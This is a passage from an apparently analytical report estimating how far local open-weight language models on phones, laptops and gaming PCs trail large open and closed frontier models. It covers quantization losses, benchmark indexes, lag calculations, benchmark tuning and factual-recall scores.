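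Compression can also lengthen a model's reasoning without changing its answers. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and Lian and colleagues found that compressed models often write more steps and repeat themselves. At 4 bits, GPTQ lengthened the reasoning by an average of 12% in Qwen3-4B and 4% in Qwen3-30B. With AWQ at 3 bits, Qwen3-4B wrote almost four times as much as the original.

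In one test on data-center software, a 4-bit model wrote enough extra text to cancel its whole speed advantage. A personal machine should still be faster at 4 bits, because it reads far fewer bytes for each token. Going from 4 bits to 3 raises generation speed by a third at most, so a model that writes three times as much at 3 bits takes longer to answer.

### Long texts and multi-step tasks

Most tests of quantization use short questions. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues, 2025) tested compressed models on texts of up to 128,000 tokens. In some tasks the model had to find a few facts hidden in a long passage, and in another it had to tell true from false claims about a novel. Compression to 8 bits lowered scores by less than 1% on average. The three 4-bit methods lowered them by 1.8%, 2.7% and 6.9%, and the losses on the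 fact-finding tasks grew with the length of the text.

Some losses were much larger than the averages suggest. BNB-nf4, the worst of the 4-bit methods, is the default 4-bit option in some popular software. With it, Llama 3.1 70B lost 59 points on a fact-finding test in 26 languages, while the similarly sized Qwen 2.5 72B gained slightly. Losses also tended to be larger in languages other than English. But these models date from 2024, and the tests didn't include the kind of file that Meta and PrismML publish for home use. Nobody can infer from these results how Qwen3.8 27B handles a long document at 4 bits, and its unusual mix of attention layers makes guessing harder.

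Compression can cause an agent to make more mistakes during a task even when its final score barely changes. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested compressed models on τ²-bench, in which a model talks to a simulated customer and uses software tools to solve the customer's problem. On the telecom tasks, Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 66.7% at 16 bits and 65.4% at 4 bits, a difference well within the noise. But the share of its tool calls that named a tool it didn't have rose from 19.5% to 38.3%.

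The score barely changed because the benchmark allows ten failed calls before it ends an attempt, and the model usually recovered in time. When Jang and colleagues recalculated the results with a limit of two failures, the gap between the original and 4-bit versions grew to 16.7 points. The 4-bit model called nearly the same nonexistent tools as the original, but more often. Qwen3.6 27B rarely called nonexistent tools at full precision, and it was just as reliable at 4 bits. Together with PrismML's figures, this is fairly strong evidence that this model, the predecessor of Qwen3.8 27B, loses little capability at 4 bits. At 8 bits, none of the models got significantly worse.

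The evidence for coding agents is less clear. *Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 115 competition programming problems, letting them run and revise their code. It found no statistically significant loss at 4 bits, but the problems were so hard that even the best model solved only 13.9% of them uncompressed. With AWQ, that model solved 10.7%, almost a quarter fewer, and the drop narrowly missed significance. The test was probably too small and too difficult to rule out a meaningful loss.

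Compression may reduce performance more on tasks closer to real applications. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) summarizes results from Dong and colleagues, who found that 4-bit compression reduced performance by 1% to 3% on tool use and workflow planning, but by 10% to 15% on real-world applications.

Results like these also depend heavily on the scoring method. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (Hu, 2026) compared how well 8-bit and 4-bit models recover when a tool temporarily fails. With the same prompt, the 4-bit version of one small Llama model scored 17.5 points higher than the 8-bit version under one scoring method, the same under another, and 28.3 points lower under a third. A single figure for how compression affects an agent's performance therefore deserves little trust.

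### A large model at 2 bits or a small one at 8?

A given amount of memory can hold a large model at low precision or one half the size at twice the precision.

*Not All Bits Are Equal* (Kim, Ewer and colleagues, 2025) compares larger models at lower precision with smaller ones at higher precision, using the Qwen3 family at 4, 8 and 16 bits and counting memory for both the weights and the KV cache. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, more parameters at 4 bits were generally the better use of memory. On AIME mathematics problems, precision mattered more. The 8-billion-parameter model at 8 bits beat the 14-billion one at 4 bits, with both taking about 9 GB. The 32-billion model at 4 bits did worse than the 14-billion one at 8 bits, which takes slightly less memory. Kim and colleagues suggest that factual knowledge depends on the number of parameters, while long calculations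 are more sensitive to rounding errors.

They didn't test anything below 4 bits, but results from Lian and colleagues allow a rough comparison at 3 bits. Qwen3-30B takes up about 11 GB at 3 bits, and Qwen3-4B takes up about 2.5 GB at 4 bits. With GPTQ, the larger model scored higher on the six reasoning benchmarks, 74.7 to 71.6, but the smaller model scored higher on a test of tool use over several rounds of conversation, 50.9% to 47.3%. Before compression, the larger model was ahead on both.

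The owner of a 128 GB laptop might have to choose between DeepSeek V4 Flash at about 2 bits per weight and Qwen3.6 27B. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* gives their uncompressed scores on the Intelligence Index as 47 and 46, respectively. The laptop can hold Qwen3.6 at 8 bits, which should lose almost nothing. DeepSeek's model probably loses a few points at 2 bits, so Qwen3.6 is likely to be at least as good. DeepSeek's model should generate text faster, though, because it uses fewer weights per token.

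With ordinary methods, a large model at 2 bits is usually a poor choice. Four or five bits is a sensible default, and a user with memory to spare can go up to 8 for mathematics, long documents or agents. Bonsai could be an exception. According to PrismML's figures, it keeps far more ability at under 2 bits than ordinary rounding does at almost 3. But its model card compares it only with other versions of 27- and 31-billion-parameter models, so it doesn't show whether a smaller model that needs about as much memory as the ternary version, such as one with 12 billion parameters at 4 bits, would do better.

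### The tested model and the one at home

Artificial Analysis computes its Intelligence Index from full-precision models running on servers, but people at home mostly run compressed copies of them. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* estimates that compressing a dense model to 4 bits would lower its score by 1 to 3 points, but cites no measurements. That estimate looks pessimistic for Qwen3.6 27B, given PrismML's figure of a 0.1-point loss on a different set of tests.

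In a comparison of local and large open models, the deduction for compression applies only to the local models. Kimi K3's published weights are already at 4 bits, and a company that runs a large model on its own servers has less need to compress it further. If the estimate of 1 to 3 points is right, the one-point gap that Willison noted between Qwen3.8 27B and much larger models would grow to 2 to 4 points for a compressed copy on a gaming card. That gap is still small, but the deduction would be much larger for a 1-bit model on a phone.

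Limited memory can also lower results at home by restricting how much text a model can handle. Meta warns in its model card that Muse Glimmer reasons at length and returns no answer and no error message if it runs out of room for text. A benchmark would count that as a wrong answer, so Meta advises testers to allow the full 131,072 tokens for each request. Someone whose graphics card is nearly full may have to set a much lower limit, and the model would then fail some of the hardest problems even if the rounding had done no harm.

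## How far do local models trail the largest open models on benchmarks?

Models that fit on a gaming graphics card have recently reached a given score about two to seven months after the first large open model did. The gap in points is less stable. On the Intelligence Index, Qwen3.8 27B was 1 point behind two leading large open models in August 2026 and 26 points behind the best one in November. Alibaba didn't change the model in between, but the index adopted a new set of tests and Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro.

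### How to compute a lag

A lag expresses a difference in scores as a length of time. EXAONE 4.0 32B, a model from the South Korean company LG that is small enough for a gaming card, came out on July 15, 2025, and scored 74.0% on GPQA Diamond, the set of difficult science questions. In Epoch AI's data, the first frontier model to score at least that high was OpenAI's o1, which came out on December 5, 2024, and scored 75.0%. EXAONE's lag on this test is the time between the two releases, which is 222 days, or 7.3 months.

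The measured lag can vary a lot with the pair of models compared, because the best frontier score rises in jumps. It was 62% in September 2024 and 75% in December, when o1 came out, so every local score in between is matched to o1. Microsoft's Phi 4 Reasoning Plus scored 68.9% on April 30, 2025, five points below EXAONE, but it trails o1 by only 146 days.

To smooth out these jumps, Epoch plotted the best scores of each group against their release dates, fitted a straight line to each group and averaged the time between the lines. It did this for four measures:

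| Measure | What it consists of | Average lag behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | An average of several benchmarks | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice exam questions | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | Difficult science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Users' votes between two models' answers | 12.4 months |

The top three rows partly overlap, because the Intelligence Index of the time included both GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. The longest lag was shrinking on LM Arena, which rates models with Elo points, as in chess. Local models gained 125 points a year there, while the frontier gained 80. The best local model in the data, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from July 2025, was rated 1,382. The first frontier model to exceed that was again o1, less than eight months earlier.

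Epoch counted a model as local if its 4-bit weights and a KV cache for 8,000 tokens fit in the memory of the best gaming card of the day. This set a limit of 28 billion parameters for Nvidia's RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the RTX 5090. Epoch notes that the limits are generous for reasoning models, which can write 20,000 tokens per answer and would need a cache more than twice as large. That matters less for a model like Qwen3.8 27B, whose cache is much smaller than Epoch assumed. Epoch also left out models that run partly in a PC's slower main memory, and it expects that including them would shorten the lags modestly.

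All four lags are measured from the closed frontier, so they don't directly show how far local models trail large open ones. Epoch had earlier estimated that open-weight models of any size trailed the closed frontier by 5 to 22 months. The 6 to 12 months for local models falls inside that range, so as of August 2025 there was no clear sign that restricting a model to one gaming card added to the lag.

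### Intelligence Index scores in 2026

Local and large open models are easiest to compare on the Intelligence Index, because the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tests both in the same way. But the company often revises the index, which can change a model's score substantially. DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, a large open model, scored 53 in August 2026 and 36 on version 4.3, which was introduced in September and included a harder test of work in a computer terminal. Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5 scored 60 in June and 50 on the new version. The gap between the two models roughly doubled, from between 7 and 9 points to 14, although neither model had changed.

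The scores in the table below are therefore comparable within a row and not between rows.

| Date | Local model | Large open models | Closed frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Qwen3.5 27B: 42 | GLM-5.1: 51 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4: 57 |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8 27B: 52 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813: 53; Kimi K3: roughly 57 to 59 | Claude Fable 5: roughly 60 to 62 |
| November 2026 | Qwen3.8 27B: 20 | GLM-5.3: 32; DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 33; Kimi K3.1 Pro: 46 | GPT-6 Astra: 57 |

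The April scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026). Qwen3.5 27B scored 42, which was 9 points behind the best large open model and 15 behind the frontier. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025, had the same score at a medium reasoning setting. Alibaba released another model in the Qwen3.5 family in late February 2026. If the 27B model came out at the same time, it trailed the frontier by at least six and a half months. The lag could be longer because another closed model may have reached 42 before GPT-5 did.

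Kimi K2.5, a large open model released on January 27, scored 47, so it passed Qwen3.5 27B's score at least a month before Qwen3.5 27B was released. By the end of April, the large open models had moved further ahead. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) lists Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro at 54, and the closed GPT-5.5 at 60.

Models with equal overall scores can have different strengths. Qwen3.5 27B beat GPT-5 at medium effort by 55 to 46 on an index of multi-step work with tools, but did much worse than GPT-5 on factual knowledge. It also used 98 million tokens to score 42 on the overall index, while Google's Gemma 4 31B used 39 million to score 39. A data center can generate the extra tokens cheaply, but on a laptop they could more than double the wait.

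August was the high point for local models. However, the one-point gap that Willison noted compared them with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, neither of which was the best open-weight model at the time. Kimi K3 was better, and in July Artificial Analysis (2026) had placed it within three points of Claude Fable 5.

K3's score on the August scale has to be estimated. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) collected June scores from version 4.1 of the index, when Fable 5 had 60 and GLM-5.2 had 51. GLM-5.2 had 53 by August, so the scale had apparently shifted by about two points. K3 would probably score 57 to 59 on the August scale, and Qwen3.8 27B would trail it, the best large open model, by 5 to 7 points and Fable 5 by 8 to 10. These gaps are small for a model with a hundredth of K3's parameters.

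The same data give a rough estimate of the lags in time. GLM-5.2 came out in mid-June, and Qwen3.8 27B scored one point lower when it came out in mid-August, so the local model was at least two months behind. yaroslavvb found that the first closed model to match GLM-5.2 was GPT-5.4, on March 5. GPT-5.4 was presumably also ahead of Qwen3.8 27B, which would put the local model at least five months behind the frontier.

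### Why the gap was so much larger in November

The results look very different in version 5.0.1 of the index, current in November. Artificial Analysis' *开放权重模型比较*, the Chinese edition of its open-weight comparison, lists Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46 and Qwen3.8 27B at 20. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* lists the closed model at 57. GPT-6 Astra no longer led by then, so Qwen3.8 27B trailed the frontier by at least 37 points.

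Part of the change comes from new large models. K3.1 Pro is far ahead of every other open-weight model on the list. Without it, the best large open model would be DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (the October 17 version), and the gap would be 13 points instead of 26.

The tests changed as well. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, about 60% of the weight in version 5.0.1 goes to tasks in which a model works through many steps with tools. One benchmark simulates business projects that last several weeks, with thousands of source files, and allows up to 500 turns per task. In another, the model must change open-source software and gets no credit if the result fails any essential check. A model that makes slightly more mistakes per step can lose most of its points on tests like these. Factual knowledge, where small models are also weak, counts for another 15%.

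Judging by the DeepSeek and Fable 5 scores, older tests probably understated the differences between models, so the August gap is probably too small, at least as a guide to long tasks. Scores of 20 and 46 don't mean that one model is less than half as capable as the other, because the index's zero point depends on how hard Artificial Analysis makes the tests.

Size alone doesn't explain the November scores either. Qwen3.8 27B beat two much larger open models, the 375-billion-parameter K2 Horizon and the 501-billion-parameter Beam 1.0, which both scored 18. A typical large open model from a less successful developer is no better than the best local one. The argument about a halt concerns the best large models, so K3.1 Pro is the relevant comparison, but much of its 26-point lead is specific to that company's model rather than shared by large models in general.

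Converting the November gap into months would require knowing when a large open model first scored 20 on version 5. That date is unknown because Artificial Analysis re-scored only the newest models when it introduced that version, according to Globaia, which publishes charts of AI progress.

### Scales that can outlast their tests

Two other measures try to avoid this problem with item response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare students who took different exams. It estimates a model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty at the same time, usually with a formula like this:

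> expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly the score rises as capability increases. If enough models have been tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, the method can place all of them on one scale, even those that share no benchmark. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes the company's newer Progress Index as an estimate of the same kind.

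The Progress Index had these scores in November 2026:

| Model | Total parameters | Progress Index |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 341 |
| Tencent Hy4 | 774 billion | 327 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 billion | 324 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 323 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 180 billion | 320 |
| Nanbeige4.3-33B | 33 billion | 306 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 27 billion | 303 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 120 billion | 284 |
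| K2 Horizon 7B | 7 billion | 263 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 254 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 117 billion | 240 |

Nanbeige4.3-33B, the best of the models that fit on a gaming card, scores 35 points below K3.1 Pro and 17 below GLM-5.3. The large models' scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*, and the small models' scores come from its *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*.

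The scale has no natural unit, but one model's scores at different settings give some idea of how large these gaps are. Qwen3.8 27B scores 303 when it reasons at great length, 283 at its low setting and 262 when it answers without reasoning first. The 38-point gap between it and K3.1 Pro is slightly smaller than the 41 points it gains from reasoning at length. The 20-point gap between it and GLM-5.3 equals the difference between its low and highest settings, so a user who chooses the low setting because a laptop is slow loses as many points as separate the two models.

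Mid-sized models, with 40 to 150 billion parameters, are too big for a gaming card but suit a laptop with a lot of memory. They do surprisingly badly. The best model in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Medium Open Source AI Models (40B-150B)*, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, is 22 points behind Nanbeige's much smaller model. Similarly, in the April results, Qwen3.5's 27-billion-parameter version tied the 122-billion one. The larger version has only 10 billion active parameters, so the smaller, dense one does more computation for each word.

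Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 180 billion parameters, so Artificial Analysis classes it as "large" (above 150 billion), but it should still fit on a high-end laptop. At about 4 bits per parameter, its weights take up 90 to 96 GB, depending on the format. A MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory should be able to hold them, though the user may have to raise the memory limit. The model scored 320, which is 3 points below GLM-5.3 and 21 below K3.1 Pro, though compression would probably lower its score a little. It should also be fast, because it has only 6 billion active parameters.

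If that works as the arithmetic suggests, the best laptop is closer to the large open models than the best gaming PC is.

### What the Epoch index adds

The Progress Index lists above cover only open-weight models. ECI also covers closed models, and Epoch AI used it to find the four-month lag of open-weight models in 2026. The average gap was 8 ECI points, about the same as the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. yaroslavvb used a different index and got a figure close to four months, 3.4 months for GLM-5.2. His figures for other models vary widely, with 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026.

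Epoch's table concentrates on models near the frontier and includes few local ones. Gemma 4 31B is listed without an ECI score. The closest available score for a local model is Qwen3.5 Flash's 144.9. Epoch identifies Flash as the hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter mixture of experts, whose open-weight version fits on a 24 GB card at 4 bits. The open-weight version wasn't the best local model of its time. It scored 37 on the Intelligence Index in April, against 42 for Qwen3.5 27B, so its lags probably somewhat overstate those of local models as a group.

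Qwen3.5 Flash came out on February 25, 2026. In Epoch's table, the first large open model to reach Qwen3.5 Flash's score was Alibaba's own Qwen3-235B, with 145.8 on July 25, 2025. The first closed model to reach it was OpenAI's o3, with 147.3 on April 16, 2025. So this local model was 215 days (seven months) behind large open models and 315 days (ten months) behind the frontier.

These numbers are uncertain. Epoch's range for Qwen3.5 Flash runs from 141.0 to 151.4. At the top of that range, it would trail the frontier by about three months, and at the bottom by more than a year. The true uncertainty may be smaller, because most models' ranges extend further up than down, and errors that raise every model's score together don't affect the lag. Epoch also recalculates old scores as it adds data. GPT-5.5 Pro scores 159.4 in this table and 161.7 in another Epoch table, a difference equal to about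 two months of frontier progress at recent rates.

### When two lags can be added

It is tempting to take a published lag for local models and add or subtract the four months for open-weight models. In the case of Qwen3.5 Flash, two lags do add up:

> lag behind the frontier = lag behind large open models + large open models' lag behind the frontier
>
> 315 days = 215 days + 100 days

This works because both parts refer to the same score on the same index. They share the date July 25, 2025, when the first large open model reached that score, so the date cancels out. Two different indexes would have no common score, and therefore no common date to cancel.

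Combining lags from different periods fails for a related reason. The 100 days describe a model from July 2025. Using the 9.8 months from December 2024 instead would bring the total to almost 17 months. Epoch's 6 to 12 months for gaming cards are already measured from the closed frontier, so adding four months would count the distance between closed and large open models twice. Subtracting four months would adjust the estimate in the right direction, but the four months apply to 2026 and the 6 to 12 months to a period that ended in August 2025.

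Gaps in points are easier to combine, as long as they come from the same index on the same day. When Qwen3.5 Flash, a local model, came out, it trailed the best large open model on ECI, Kimi K2.5 (148.2), by 3.3 points and the best closed model, Gemini 3.1 Pro (156.6), by 11.8.

Most of that distance in points was between the large open and closed models, but seven of the ten months were between the local model and the large open ones. A small difference in score amounted to a long lag because the best large open models had been improving slowly, gaining only 2.4 points in the six months before Kimi K2.5.

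### Phones

Models small enough for phones need separate tests. With a few billion parameters, they score close to zero on tasks that take a frontier model many steps, so those tasks cannot distinguish good small models from bad ones. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence at pocket scale* (2026) instead uses five easier or shorter tests: calling software tools, following precise instructions, recalling facts, GPQA Diamond and competition mathematics. The overall score is the simple average of the five.

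The study covered 41 builds of small models, all compressed to 4 bits or fewer. Each had to fit in 8 GB with room for 8,000 tokens of text. Artificial Analysis tested the compressed files, so these scores, unlike those in the main index, reflect the accuracy lost to rounding. Liquid AI, which develops small models, measured how fast the builds ran on phones, and 33 of the builds worked on an iPhone 17 Pro.

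The main ranking allows 16,000 tokens per problem, including the model's reasoning. Two models share first place with 63 points, Nanbeige4.2-3B and Liquid AI's own LFM2.5-2.6B. Liquid AI's model needs 8.0 seconds and 2.3 GB to read a page or two of text and write a short reply, while Nanbeige's needs 21.4 seconds and 4.0 GB. If the ranking left out how often a model admits that it doesn't know an answer, three models would rank above Liquid AI's.

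The order depends heavily on how long the models may write:

| Model | Up to 16,000 tokens | Up to 64,000 tokens | One minute on an iPhone 17 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 63 | 65 | 18 |
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 63 | 64 | 38 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, with reasoning | 61 | 64 | 14 |
| Ling 3.0 Tiny | 59 | 66 | — |
| LFM2.5-8B-A1B | 58 | — | 47 |

Qwen3.5 9B reached the 16,000-token limit on 29% of its attempts, which lowered its score. The higher limit mostly fixes this, but a phone doesn't have enough memory for that much text, and generating it at 55 tokens a second would take about twenty minutes.

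The one-minute limit is closer to how people use a phone, and it nearly reverses the ranking. Nanbeige's model writes 14 tokens a second, or about 850 in a minute, so it rarely finishes reasoning. The top model, LFM2.5-8B-A1B, has about a billion active parameters, so it can write much more in that time, but its score still falls from 58 to 47. An attacker might leave a phone running overnight, so the 16,000-token ranking is a better guide to what phones could do in an emergency.

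A score of 63 on this set can't be used to estimate where a phone model would rank on the Intelligence Index, because the tests, token limits and compression are all different. The phone study can be compared with older frontier results on one benchmark, GPQA Diamond, where Qwen3.5 9B scored 79% without reasoning. In Epoch's August 2025 data, the first frontier model with that score was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. By this measure, phones were no more than 18 months behind the frontier when the study appeared in August 2026.

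That is a weak basis for a general estimate. GPQA Diamond is multiple-choice, a format a small model can handle better than a long task, and developers have targeted it for years. On the Progress Index, K2 Horizon 7B, which would take about 4 GB at 4 bits, scored 263 at full precision. That is higher than Gemma 4 31B, one of the two leading models under 32 billion parameters in April 2026, but 78 points below K3.1 Pro.

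### The gap by device

The scores in the table below are from the Progress Index, because it has recent results for every size of open-weight model. The lags come from the calculations above, and some are for earlier models. For a gaming PC, the shorter lags are minimums for Qwen3.8 27B in August 2026, and the longer ones are for Qwen3.5 Flash in February.

The laptop's lag behind large open models has to be inferred. GLM-5.2, from June, was only slightly better than Qwen3.8 27B, so the first large open model to reach 320 was probably Kimi K3 in July or a later model. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next was on the list by late November, a little over four months after K3.

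These lags are also measured at a model's release, and they grow until a better local model replaces it. Qwen3.8 27B was at least five months behind the frontier when it came out. In late November it was still within 3 points of the best model for a gaming card, but the frontier had passed its level more than eight months earlier. For a halt on a particular day, the relevant lag is the one on that day, not the shorter one at release.

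| Device | Best model that fits | Progress Index | Gap to Kimi K3.1 Pro | Lag behind large open models | Lag behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | K2 Horizon 7B | 263 | 78 points | unknown | up to 18 months, on GPQA Diamond only |
| PC with a 24 GB or 32 GB gaming card | Nanbeige4.3-33B | 306 | 35 points | about 2 to 7 months | about 5 to 10 months |
| MacBook Pro with 128 GB | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 320 | 21 points | probably no more than about 4 months | unknown |
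| Server with eight B300 chips | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 341 | none | none | about 4 months, the 2026 average for the best open-weight models |

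## Do the benchmarks understate the gap?

The benchmarks probably do understate the gap, most of all for factual knowledge and long tasks. Many people also suspect that developers tune open-weight models to the tests. Decent evidence supports this, but nearly all of it concerns large models, so it is more useful for judging the gap between open-weight and closed models than the gap between local models and large open ones.

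### Tuning to the tests

A developer can raise a model's test score without making the model more useful. The crudest way is to let the test's questions and answers into the training data, on purpose or through carelessness. Another is to train the model on practice tasks built to closely resemble the test, which *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes as easy to do with public benchmarks. Keeping the questions private prevents the first method but only hinders the second, because a developer can still imitate the type of task.

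If developers tune open-weight models for public benchmarks more than they tune closed ones, open-weight models should lag further on private tests. A 2026 analysis found that the best open-weight models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind the best closed ones on 9 public benchmarks, and 8 to 10 months behind on 8 private ones.

The analysis divided each benchmark's scale into thresholds, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measured the lag at each one. DeepSeek's R1, for example, passed several thresholds in January 2025, 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview, and each counts as a separate gap. The result uses about 110 such gaps, each dated by when an open-weight model closed it. Dating them by when they opened would bias the recent figures downward, because the longest recent gaps are still open and can't be measured yet.

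By this method, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and has since grown on both public and private tests. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, also reports that the gap reopened in 2025 after briefly closing in 2024. Cloutier and colleagues at SemiAnalysis report the opposite trend. In their own test runs, open-weight models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, the first reasoning model, but only 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the first dependable agent. The two findings are compatible because Cloutier and colleagues measure how long open-weight models take to match the first model of each kind, and frontier models may have improved a lot by then.

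The extra four months on private tests may not come entirely from tuning. The public and private benchmarks cover different subjects, and every benchmark that the analysis classed as "reasoning" was private, so open-weight models might simply be weaker at what the private tests measure. Evaluators who want to keep their questions secret may also avoid a Chinese developer's own service, and often use an outside hosting company that promises to keep no data. Some of these hosts run the models with subtle faults, which lowers the scores and makes the gap look larger. Two of the private test families may also have favored closed models. OpenAI had access to material from the mathematics test FrontierMath, and some of the ARC-AGI puzzles have passed through closed companies' servers during testing. Only 6 of the 17 benchmarks had a single independent evaluator who ran every model under comparable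 conditions.

An open-weight model also does very well on some private tests. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came second on AA-Briefcase, a fully private test of long office projects, with an Elo rating of 1,543 to Claude Fable 5's 1,574. On an ordinary Elo scale, a 31-point difference means the stronger side wins about 54% of comparisons. Artificial Analysis (2026) also ranked K3 first, with 53%, on AutomationBench-AA, a set of 657 private tasks in simulated office software. If K3 were close to the frontier mostly because of leaked questions, it should have done worse on both tests.

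Artificial Analysis (2026) gave private questions more weight in its Intelligence Index in September "to prevent gaming". In version 5, released in late October, private questions or hidden answers account for 60% of the weight. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, from the Chinese news site IT之家, reports that the gap between the best open model and the overall leader grew from 3 points to 12 with the new version. The site attributes the increase to the removal of inflated scores.

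That explanation is probably incomplete, since Artificial Analysis made the tests harder and longer at the same time. One of the widest gaps is on HLE-Diamond, a set of difficult academic questions, where IT之家 reports scores of 37% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 68% for Claude Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis lists HLE-Diamond as not private, so any tuning to it by open-weight developers would have narrowed that gap.

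There is much less evidence for small models. The analysis of 17 benchmarks timed the first open-weight model of any size to reach each score, and that model was probably a large one in most cases. Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to optimize for particular tests, but this is a judgment about incentives and comes with no figure. *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) mentions many complaints that Alibaba had tuned the flagship of its Qwen3.5 family to benchmarks. Lambert thinks that faults in Alibaba's own service, rather than tuning, may have caused some of the model's odd behavior. He builds open models at the research institute Ai2 and calls himself one of their biggest advocates, so his doubts about their scores deserve some weight. But the flagship is a large model, and it is unclear whether the same complaints apply to the 27-billion-parameter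 version.

A halt raises two comparisons, and tuning for benchmarks affects them differently. Alibaba and Moonshot AI both want good scores, so tuning inflates the results of both Qwen3.8 27B and Kimi K3.1 Pro, and much of the effect should cancel when the two are compared. Correcting for it would widen the gap only if developers of small models tune more, as Epoch suspects. Less of the effect cancels in a comparison with the closed frontier, so the lag of 5 to 10 months for a gaming PC is probably too short, but adding four months would apply a rough result about large models to small ones.

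### Factual knowledge

A language model stores what it learns during training in its weights. Even a small model learns the rules of grammar and algebra, because they are useful in a vast number of texts. The year of a minor court ruling is useful only where that ruling comes up, and storing it takes up a little of the model's capacity. There are far more such facts than any model can hold, and a model with fewer weights holds fewer of them.

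AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, tests this kind of recall. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. One asks for the energy content of coal coke to one decimal place. The models get no search engine or other tools, and their instructions are to answer only when confident. The score is:

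> index = 100 × (correct answers − incorrect answers) ÷ all questions

Partly correct answers and refusals count as 0. A model that is right and wrong equally often scores 0, and one that gets everything wrong scores −100.

In April 2026, Artificial Analysis reported scores of −42 for Qwen3.5 27B, −45 for Gemma 4 31B, −30 for the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model and −10 for GPT-5 at its medium setting. These scores depend on how readily a model guesses as well as on how much it knows. Jackson and colleagues note that a model would score 0 if it declined every question, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models they tested. MiniCPM5-1B, with about a billion parameters, comes close to doing this. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard in September, it had a hallucination rate of 1%, meaning that of the questions it didn't answer correctly, it gave wrong answers to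 only 1%. A model with that rate cannot score below −1, however little it knows, so it scores higher than GPT-5 did.

The hallucination rate makes it possible to separate knowledge from guessing. If both it and the index are written as fractions, the share of correct answers is:

> accuracy = (index + hallucination rate) ÷ (1 + hallucination rate)

Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 both have a trillion parameters. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored K2.5 at −11 and K2.6 at 6, and attributes the improvement mainly to a fall in the hallucination rate from 65% to 39%. The formula gives an accuracy of about 33% for K2.5 and 32% for K2.6. So K2.6 was no more accurate than K2.5, and its entire 17-point gain came from guessing less. That gain is larger than the 12-point gap between the small and large Qwen3.5 models.

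Even without a hallucination rate, the index sets an upper limit on accuracy. Qwen3.5 27B gave more wrong answers than right ones, by a margin equal to 42% of all questions, so it answered at most 29% correctly. It reached 29% only if it attempted every question and got the other 71% wrong.

| Model | Total parameters | Index | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | −45 | at most 28% |
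| Qwen3.5 27B | 27 billion | −42 | at most 29% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 397 billion | −30 | at most 35% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | −11 | about 33% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 6 | about 32% |
| GPT-5 | not public | −10 (medium setting) | 39% (high setting) |

Part of the local models' deficit is therefore real. Qwen3.5 27B trails GPT-5 by at least 10 percentage points in accuracy. It trails the trillion-parameter Kimi models by at least 3, and by more if it declined some questions. The frontier has since moved much further ahead, and by September Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67% correctly. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) announcement, accuracy also tended to rise with size across open-weight models, though the index did not always rise. More reasoning doesn't help much, because a model can't work out the date of a ruling if it never stored that date. GPT-5 had the same index at its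 low and medium reasoning settings.

Poor recall of facts, as measured by AA-Omniscience, explains less than half of the gap on the current Intelligence Index. Version 5 of the index gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on this test and another 5% to avoiding wrong guesses. No model's accuracy was above 67% in September, so a model that matched the highest accuracy and never guessed wrong would gain about 12 points over one that scored zero on both measures. Kimi K3.1 Pro leads Qwen3.8 27B by 26 points, so at least 14 must come from other tests, which are mostly long tasks.

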